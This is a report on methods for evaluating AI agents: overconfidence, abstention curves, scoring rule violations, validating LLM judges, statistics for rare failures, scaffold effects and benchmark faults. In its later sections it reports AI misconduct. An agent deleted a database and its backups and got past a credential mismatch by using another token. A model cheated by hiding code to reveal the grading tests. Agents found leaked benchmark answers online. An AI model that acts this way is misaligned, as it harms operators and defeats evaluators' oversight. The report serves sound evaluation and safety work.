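
| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate is far too high. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more. For all three models, discrimination was slightly better before the task than after an ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the estimate before the task was 45% and came with a correct description of the main risk, but it rose to 82% once the reviewer saw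 the finished change, which failed. With 100 tasks, however, none of the differences in discrimination is statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% intervals run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the task and from 0.42 to 0.67 after the review.

Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the task, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

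The researchers also asked for estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but the drop was similar in runs that went on to succeed and runs that went on to fail. An airline that interrupted runs because of such a drop would therefore stop some that were going to succeed as well as some that were going to fail.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a different pattern on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 70 tool calls per task and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every call and again after submitting an answer. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. For four of the ten, all from OpenAI, the estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly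 better after the task than at the first step. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a second copy. The studies found that agents overestimate their chances of success, but they don't show whether it is better to ask before or after an attempt. The answers inform different decisions, so a protocol could require both, with the results reported separately. The models tested are no longer the newest, so the size of the overestimate may have changed.

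### Letting the agent decline

Users want to know how much work an agent can do unsupervised at an acceptable error rate. Testers can measure this directly by letting the agent accept or decline each task. Researchers call this selective prediction, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between making errors and rejecting cases.

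Coverage is the share of tasks that the agent accepts, and risk is the share of accepted tasks that it gets wrong. Testers set a confidence threshold, measure both, and repeat with other thresholds to draw a curve. If agent E accepts everything, its risk is 20% at 100% coverage. If it accepts only the runs on which it reports 90% confidence, its risk falls to 10% at 80% coverage. Agent C can only accept everything or nothing, so a threshold never lowers its risk.

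The area under this curve summarises the result, but it depends on both accuracy and how well the confidence sorts the runs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, figures that are easier for a buyer to use. Some systems decide for themselves when to decline, so they produce only one point on the curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a system with a threshold-based one by adjusting the threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

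An agent may also decline tasks it would have completed correctly. Eight of agent E's 20 declined runs would have succeeded. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested eleven models on single questions. One method referred about 100 questions per model for review, but the ordinary method had answered only 31.3% of them wrongly. A protocol should therefore count the correct work that a threshold prevents.

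Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, have come close to a procedure that a buyer could use. Their systems searched patient records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system reported its confidence with its verdict. The researchers used 375 cases to choose a threshold below which a clinician would review the verdict, then froze it and checked it on another 375. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

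share accepted × success rate on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Ranking them by accuracy alone would not have shown this difference in staff time.

But much of the improvement comes from the reviewers. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and to leave a margin, they chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half of the cases. Under the same assumptions, about 48% of cases would need review for either system if they were picked at random. Using stated confidence to pick them therefore lowered the review rate by roughly nine percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5. Nobody measured the reviewers' accuracy, and 90% may be too high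 because the cases that reach them may be harder than average.

Testers can try every threshold here on one set of saved runs, because the agent has already finished when the clinician steps in. If the agent can stop halfway and ask for help, the answer changes what it does next, so testers need new runs for each rule about when to stop. This makes the test more expensive for agents that delete data or move money, where stopping early is most useful.

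Barkan and colleagues let models accept or decline each of nine short programming contracts, offered in series, that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. A model that accepted all of them would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half, and its profit rose, although it did not get better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated confidence, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

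The payments determine how confident an agent should be before it accepts. If gains and losses are equal, it should accept when its confidence is above 50%. If a wrong refund costs the airline four times what a correct one saves, it should accept only above 80%. A protocol can have testers publish the whole curve and let users choose the threshold.

### When confidence becomes a target

Developers can train agents to report their confidence more accurately. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that some already do, because calibration has improved while discrimination has hardly changed. Companies do not publish enough about their training to confirm this.

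Hathidara trained a small agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward based on the Brier score. This reward is highest on average when the agent reports its true chance of success. In a simulated household, four versions of the training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Because most runs failed, much of the gain came from the agent learning to report low numbers. But discrimination in the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. It became better at recognising tasks it would fail, but no better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In a second text-based environment, it also became slightly better at telling such attempts apart.

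So training on confidence can make stated confidence more informative, at least for a small agent in a simple setting, but it can also make other predictors of failure less reliable. Before a related round of training on recorded runs, the randomness of the model's token choices predicted failure better than its stated confidence did. Afterwards, that randomness predicted failure worse than chance in two of three environments, so a monitoring tool that relied on it would have stopped working there.

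A condition of approval creates different incentives, because a developer only has to reach the required score. If the condition is low calibration error, the developer can meet it by rescaling the confidence the agent reports. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex and cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the model got no better at separating successes from failures. The rescaling also may not work for other tasks. An agent adjusted to report 80% confidence on a public benchmark would have a calibration error of 0.20 if it still reported 80% at an airline where it succeeds 60% of the time.

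The Brier score alone is no safer as a condition for approval, since an agent that gave up on every task and reported 0% confidence would score perfectly. A limit on risk alone would reward an agent that declined everything except the easiest requests. An approval test would also have to require minimum accuracy and coverage, and use tasks the developer has not seen. Rescaling the agent's stated confidence would not help a developer pass a limit on risk at a fixed coverage, because the runs would stay in the same order of confidence.

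## Rule violations and rare severe failures

A limit on how many accepted tasks an agent gets wrong counts all errors equally, and it does not count a skipped identity check if the final booking is correct. A protocol therefore has to measure harm separately from failure. Testers write down the rules, check the full record of each run for violations, grade the severity of each violation, and report frequency and severity separately.

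### Writing rules that testers can apply

For τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues wrote rules about personal data, identity checks, wrong amounts, cancellations or changes that the customer did not request, and customers who talk the agent out of following the policy. The rules also list what testers should not flag, such as an agent refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids.

"Verify identity" is too vague for a standard, since one tester may accept a booking reference as proof and another may not. A stricter version would require the agent to match two named details against the database before it opens the account. Software can check this from the order of the tool calls and the values in them. Testers need the complete record of those calls, because the final state of the database doesn't show what the agent looked at.

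A protocol also has to cover violations that an agent attempts but is blocked from completing. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues don't flag dangerous code if a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) blocked it. But an agent that fails to delete a database because it lacks permission may succeed at a company with looser permissions, so testers should report blocked attempts separately.

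### Frequency times severity

The Princeton study combines the two results in one formula:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × expected severity

P(violation) is the share of runs in which the agent broke at least one rule. Expected severity is the average severity score of those runs, where a low-severity violation scores 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If the agent breaks several rules in one run, only the most severe violation counts.

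Suppose agent G breaks a rule in 20 of 100 runs, always with low severity, and agent H breaks it in 5 of 100, always with high severity. Both score 0.95, although an airline might accept G and reject H. Average severity is also misleading by itself. If an agent with ten low and two high violations stops committing the low ones, its average severity rises from 0.375 to 1, even though it now behaves better. Testers can avoid both problems by publishing the number of violations at each severity grade.

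Most violations Rabanser and colleagues found were of low to moderate severity. But they warn that even a few severe ones, such as exposing personal data without authorisation, can be very harmful.

The researchers exclude the safety score from overall reliability so that averaging does not hide rare catastrophes, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that deleted the whole database in one of 130 runs and otherwise followed every rule would score 0.99. An airline that treats safety as a condition of use therefore needs to check the number of severe violations as well as the score.

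The weights are a convention, and their labels are easy to misread. In the study, a language model scores severity from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as "high" and give exposed personal data as an example, but the calculation treats that range as medium, with a weight of 0.5. A laboratory that relied on the label "high" would use a weight of 1 and report twice the harm for the same run. A standard could instead define the grades by facts, such as how much money was at stake, how many people the violation affected and whether its effects were reversible.

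### Can a language model find the violations?

People would take too long to read thousands of records, so testers usually use a language model, known as a judge. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o and left comparing its verdicts with human ones to future work.

Other researchers have compared automated judges with human reviewers, with mixed results. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, two people agreed on 210 of 216 records, and the automated judge matched them on 202 of those 210. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people agreed on only 128 of 160 agent records, and the judge, GPT-5.4, matched them on 109 of those 128. Part of the gap is probably because the LPS-Bench reviewers had a written safety criterion for each case, while the ForesightSafety-SAGE reviewers had to decide whether the agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries throughout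 an interaction. Newer judges still make mistakes. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manually checked safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversation records, even though conversations are simpler to judge than long sequences of tool calls.

Long records are especially hard to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with the majority verdict of three people on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on specific checks, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking every action through a long log. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists other errors to test for, including favoring longer records and missing wrong values in a tool call. For example, an airline's judge could miss that an agent had refunded $400 instead of $40.

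Giving the judge more to read does not necessarily help. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read full transcripts, including every tool call, and the code of the benchmark's own grader, which combines a judge with fixed software checks. Gemini missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that this grader caught, and it sometimes explained away what the agent had done. With audit logs added, Gemini missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

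When violations are rare, high overall agreement can hide a judge's errors. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, gave the same label as a human reviewer to about 95% of 855 responses from agents with an empty memory. Labeling every response safe would have matched the reviewer on 90%. Claude flagged 79 of the 83 unsafe responses but also 35 safe ones, so 31% of its flags were wrong.

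The share of wrong flags grows as agents improve. Suppose a judge with the same error rates examined 10,000 runs of an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of them. It would catch about 95 of the 100 violations and raise about 450 false alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, points to a standard correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

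This correction works well for common violations but badly for rare ones. If the testers in this example assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 4.5%, their corrected estimate would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. For rare violations, people have to read the flagged records.

### How to validate a judge

A standard should require software checks for every rule that testers can express in terms of tool calls, and use the judge only for the rest. For each rule the judge checks, at least two people should independently label a sample of records without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include records the judge passed, because checking only the records it flagged would not reveal the violations it missed. Laboratories should report the judge's missed violations and false alarms, the level of agreement between the labelers, and the judge's version and instructions.

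A random sample may contain hardly any severe violations, so testers also need to plant some. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and kept the original runs for comparison. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected these faults, because it saw exactly the same text for the correct runs, which it flagged at the same rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Real records are longer and messier, but the method would suit a standard because it shows when a judge flags many runs without detecting faults.

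If the judge model catches all of 59 independent planted violations, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations of that kind. It would have to catch all of 299 to show, with the same confidence, that it misses fewer than 1%. Testers would need to validate the judge again if they changed the model or its instructions.

### What a clean test can prove

The same arithmetic determines how many runs an agent needs. If the chance of a severe failure is p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in n runs is

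1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who want 95% confidence choose the number of trials, n, so that an agent exactly at the permitted failure rate would have a 95% chance of failing at least once. This makes n about 3 divided by the permitted rate.

| Required reliability | Permitted failure rate | Runs needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
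| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

The last three rows span the range that the Princeton University researchers expect unsupervised agents to need in critical settings. Their τ-bench test has 26 tasks with five runs each, or 130 runs. An agent that broke no rules in these runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 2.3%, or 11% if it were like agent A, whose repeated runs add no information.

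A good agent can also fail such a test by bad luck. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 runs, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. A protocol can allow one failure, but it then needs about 4,700 runs for the same confidence. It has to fix the number of runs and the number of allowed failures in advance, or a seller could repeat the test until the agent passed.

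A test needs even more runs when its judge misses violations. If the judge catches only 15 of every 27, as in *Claw-Eval*, the test needs about 5,400 runs instead of 3,000.

### The old argument against relying on tests

Engineers debated this problem for aircraft software more than thirty years ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

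Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but the remaining bugs appear more and more rarely. In one of their examples, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But no feasible test can confirm independence at such low rates. In an experiment with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

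Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no other evidence, the chance that a system survives a further period t after a failure-free period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The odds of another failure-free period of the same length are therefore even. By this formula, an agent that has completed 3,000 runs without a severe failure has only a 23% chance of handling its next 10,000 requests without one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

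### How much of the argument applies to agents

Testing for rare failures is more feasible for agents than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below one per 10 million hours. An airline's agent that handles 1,000 requests an hour and fails severely on one in 100,000 would fail about once every 100 hours, which they would class as low reliability. They also made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test much faster. Many agents come close to this, since testers can run copies in parallel. At five minutes per run, 300,000 runs would take 25,000 hours one after another, or about 25 hours on 1,000 copies. At $1 per run, they would cost $300,000, which is a lot for one buyer but affordable for a large developer.

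Agents have more trouble meeting the other conditions. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that statistically represent actual use, and 300,000 runs of τ-bench's verified tasks would still cover only 26 situations. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers regain confidence only after another long period without failure. A new model or a rewritten prompt creates the same problem for an agent, and a provider may change the model after the test but before the first customer uses the agent.

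A developer's good record adds only a little confidence. If all nine of its earlier products met their reliability target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an expected chance of 10/11, or 91%, that the tenth will too. That is far too uncertain to support a claim of 99.999%.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible. The limit was now whether engineers could trust the test harness and whatever decides if a result is correct. For agents, a judge often makes that decision. If the judge had a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, people would have to read about 13,500 false alarms from 300,000 clean runs.

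They also said that no single numerical limit applies to all systems. With a few thousand different realistic cases, testers could establish that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They would need hundreds of thousands of cases for 1 in 100,000, and three billion runs without a failure for 1 in a billion.

### Evidence beyond random testing

Testers need fewer runs if they concentrate on risky cases. Suppose only 2% of an airline's requests could lead the agent to cause severe harm. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 100,000, the agent has to fail on fewer than 1 in 2,000 of those requests. Showing this takes about 6,000 runs without a failure, instead of 300,000. The method works only if testers can identify the risky 2% and the remaining requests are harmless. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task when it deleted the database, so a tester who picked dangerous-looking requests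 would probably have left that task out.

Evidence from use accumulates quickly, since an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day reaches 300,000 in a month. But real customers suffer the failures, and the airline has to notice them, which is hard when nobody complains about a skipped identity check. As a compromise, the airline could have staff approve every cancellation and large refund at first, so that it can count bad proposals before they do harm. Even a long record of good performance does not rule out a severe failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

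Testers can use near-miss reports to find failures they have overlooked. The Princeton researchers recommend a system like aviation's anonymous, structured incident reports, with each incident linked to the agent property that failed. For example, an airline could report that a permission check stopped its agent from making a deletion, and other airlines could add that case to their tests. Voluntary reports can't provide a failure rate, though, because nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported or how many runs had no incident.

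### Limiting what the agent can do

Companies can also make some severe failures much harder to cause. They can give the agent a token that doesn't permit deletion, or have software hold every refund above $500 until a supervisor approves it. Engineers can check a rule this short much more thoroughly than they can check the agent. The rule won't stop a $40 refund that the policy forbids, so violations within the permitted range still need the ordinary test. The Princeton researchers also recommend ways to undo an agent's actions, which make a violation less severe but not rarer. Backups don't help if the agent deletes them too, as PocketOS's agent did.

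Combining an agent with a software limit reduces the number of trials needed to test for rare failures, but only if the agent and the limit fail independently. In that case, if the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in one run out of 1,000 and the limit fails to stop one attempt in 1,000, a deletion should occur about once in a million runs, and testers could check each rate with a few thousand trials. Butler and Finelli rejected the same assumption of independence for programs that vote. An agent may also find a way around a limit, as PocketOS's agent did when it got past a credential mismatch by using another token. Testers should therefore try the limit against an agent that is looking for a way around it, as well as against a random selection of forbidden commands.

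They should also count the permitted actions that the limit blocks by mistake. The tests in *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules on agents through the operating system, record both these and the violations that get through. An airline needs both figures, because staff have to process every legitimate refund that the software refuses.

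## Comparing agents fairly, across systems and over time

An airline's agent looks safer in a test if software holds its large refunds for approval, even though its model and prompts are unchanged. A fair comparison therefore starts with deciding what to compare.

### A model, an agent or a deployment

A company building its own agent needs to compare models, while one buying a finished product needs to compare agents, because each product combines a model with a particular scaffold. An airline already using an agent needs results for its own deployment, which includes the agent's permissions and the controls around it. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by its model version, scaffold, tools, credentials, hosting and accountable owner, and the period when that configuration was in force. If several agents work together, the description also has to state what each agent may delegate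 and to which others.

A scaffold can make a very large difference to a model's performance. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with human players, not simply on the share of runs that succeed. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's private reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize calls both of these harnesses, but managing a model's memory is a function of the scaffold.

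ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs (rounded here to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
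| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings as well as different harnesses. At the same reasoning setting, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

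OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not name the harness in the sentence that gives the 99.9%, so readers could easily miss that it was not the Standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was far ahead on either figure, but only the comparison of 62.7% with 7.8% was like for like.

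A leaderboard can also rank agents reliably but the models behind them unreliably. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where Princeton researchers publicly compare agents on nine benchmarks. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well each benchmark's ranking would hold up with other, similar tasks. For model–scaffold pairs, the scores ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. For models, whose ranking also has to hold up with other scaffolds, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

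Adding tasks hardly helps in the second case. With an unlimited number of tasks, the highest possible value is

M / (M + S / number of scaffolds)

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, and S is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. If M and S are equal, the share of variance in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences is at most 0.5 when the models are tested with one scaffold and at most 0.8 with four. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many tasks would raise this share only from 0.148 to 0.153.

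These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The estimated agreement between two scaffolds on how to rank models on Online Mind2Web is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. A benchmark with more scaffolds would narrow this interval. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard had 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds, although it gives less detail about costs than HAL.

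### One scaffold for everyone, or each developer's best

Testers can give every model the same scaffold to find out which does better with that particular interface. Alternatively, they can let each developer submit its best agent under equal budgets to find out what a customer can get.

ARC Prize originally used only a common scaffold. According to The Decoder, this was so that the benchmark would measure the model's intelligence and not the work of the people who built a system around it. Specially built scaffolds can be very narrow. With a hand-built scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

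But a simple scaffold is not necessarily neutral. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

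OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings made the comparison fair. According to The Decoder, they disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. ARC Prize's own results for Astra later showed a similar effect, and ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses with separate labels.

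The choice of a common scaffold can also determine which developer's models score highest. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. A tester who used only one of them would have unintentionally favoured one company's models. Testers who make claims about models should therefore use several scaffolds and report the results for each.

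Letting developers choose the scaffold avoids this problem but rewards preparation for the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software tasks. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. An airline can use a scaffold built for customer service, but not one built for 50 known test requests. If developers choose the scaffold, the tasks have to stay hidden until they have submitted their agents, and customers have to be able to buy or build the submitted agent.

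Testers also need several benchmarks to support a claim about models across many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of roughly 0.71, while running HAL's full set costs more than $47,000. An airline testing its refund agent has little reason to cover so many kinds of work, because the agent doesn't need to write scientific code.

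### Equal budgets

An agent with more time, tokens or money can try more approaches and check its work more often. Testers therefore need to limit these resources, but agents that use the same amount of one may use very different amounts of another.

A limit on tokens ignores their price. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On three of eight benchmarks, no model got better results than Opus with the same number of tokens or fewer. When they compared cost instead of tokens, this was true on only one benchmark. A spending limit is closer to what a buyer cares about, but prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. The time an agent takes depends on the servers. HAL runs many agents at once, and its team warns that the resulting delays would not represent normal use.

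A protocol could set a spending limit per task and require testers to publish token counts and the date of the price list, so that anyone can recalculate the costs later. It also has to specify what happens when an agent reaches the limit. The simplest rule is to count the run as a failure and report how often this happens.

Even under the same limit, agents may spend very different amounts. On HAL's version of the τ-bench airline tasks, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* shows two agents with 56.0% accuracy, but one cost $42 to test and the other $11. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. For the price of one GPT-5 run, a researcher could run o4-mini about five times and keep the best program, if there is a way to tell which one is best.

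Reasoning settings need the same care because "high" has no common meaning. Kapoor and colleagues used 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose its budgets. More reasoning doesn't always help. In 21 of the 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the Standard harness, and the cheapest run used the maximum setting.

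A tester who tries six settings and reports the best one will, on average, overstate how well the agent does. Astra's 99.9% was the highest of six scores between 96.7% and 99.9%, and differences that small could be chance. Testers can choose the setting in advance or publish all the results, as ARC Prize did.

### Faulty tasks

Two agents with the same scaffold and budget still can't be compared fairly if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. In a 2025 review, Cuadron and colleagues had found wrong answers in some of these tasks and ambiguous instructions in others. Without them, accuracy was higher for all the agents, and measured safety and predictability improved for almost all of them.

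If all 24 faulty tasks rejected correct answers, a perfect agent would score 52% on the full set of 50. Some faulty tasks may still accept correct answers, so a good agent can score higher. HAL still uses the full set, and its best agents score 56%. A buyer can't tell how much of the remaining 44% comes from the agents' mistakes and how much from faulty tasks.

In 2025, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help benchmark developers find such faults. It covers whether solving a task requires the intended ability, whether a passing score means that the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report known weaknesses. τ-bench shows why the second point matters. Its harness mainly checks the final state of the database, so an agent that did nothing could pass a task where the correct outcome is to change nothing. Testers can find such tasks by running an agent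 that does nothing. They can also find tasks where the harness rejects correct solutions by having a person solve each task and checking that the solution passes.

Some faults appear only when a benchmark is run with a particular scaffold. AssistantBench's instructions are to return an empty answer if the agent can't find the information, but one scaffold's instructions were to give an answer and mark it as false. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models followed the scaffold's instructions and explained why they had no answer, which the benchmark scored as a wrong answer. In about 40% of the failed tasks they examined on three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Not all of these obstacles caused the failure, but testers should look for them before they blame the agent.

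Testers also have to correct grading errors in the same way for all agents. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 77.8% automatically and 95.5% after people had checked the grading, a difference of about eight of the 45 tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold, HAL's summary lists only the automatic score of 62.2%, so a fair comparison would use the automatic score of 77.8% for Opus. If testers examine only the tasks that their favourite agent failed, they will find only errors that lowered its score.

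### When an agent cheats

An agent can also pass a task without doing it. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

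METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

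METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Discarding runs made the estimate especially uncertain, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

The effect on accuracy would usually be smaller. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 runs but cheats in ten of those 80. Its accuracy is 70% if testers count the ten as failures, 78% if they discard them, and 80% if they accept them.

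In a reliability test, testers should count cheating as a failure and also report it as a rule violation. An agent that invents a plausible result instead of calculating it has not done what its user asked. Counting cheating as a failure may understate what the agent could do honestly, so a study of dangerous abilities might also need the higher figures. If testers publish the number of detected cases, readers can calculate all three figures.

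The rule only works if testers look equally hard for cheating in every agent. Otherwise, an agent that hides its cheating well will beat one that cheats openly. Testers also need to state plainly what the task forbids. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Leaked answers and recognised tests

Some agents find the answers to a test online. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of agents' runs, and found eight runs on AssistantBench in which agents had located the answers in either a copy of the benchmark on the website Hugging Face or a research paper. Such a search might not reveal whether a model had seen the answers during training.

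Testers can look for this kind of contamination by comparing scores on public tasks with scores on private tasks of the same kind. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games but 7.8% on the semi-private set that ARC Prize uses for its official leaderboard. The public games could have leaked into training, or they could be easier. To tell these explanations apart, testers would have to create all the tasks by the same process and assign them to the two sets at random. To limit contamination, Princeton encrypts the records it publishes from HAL so that programs collecting text from the web don't pick up the tasks and answers.

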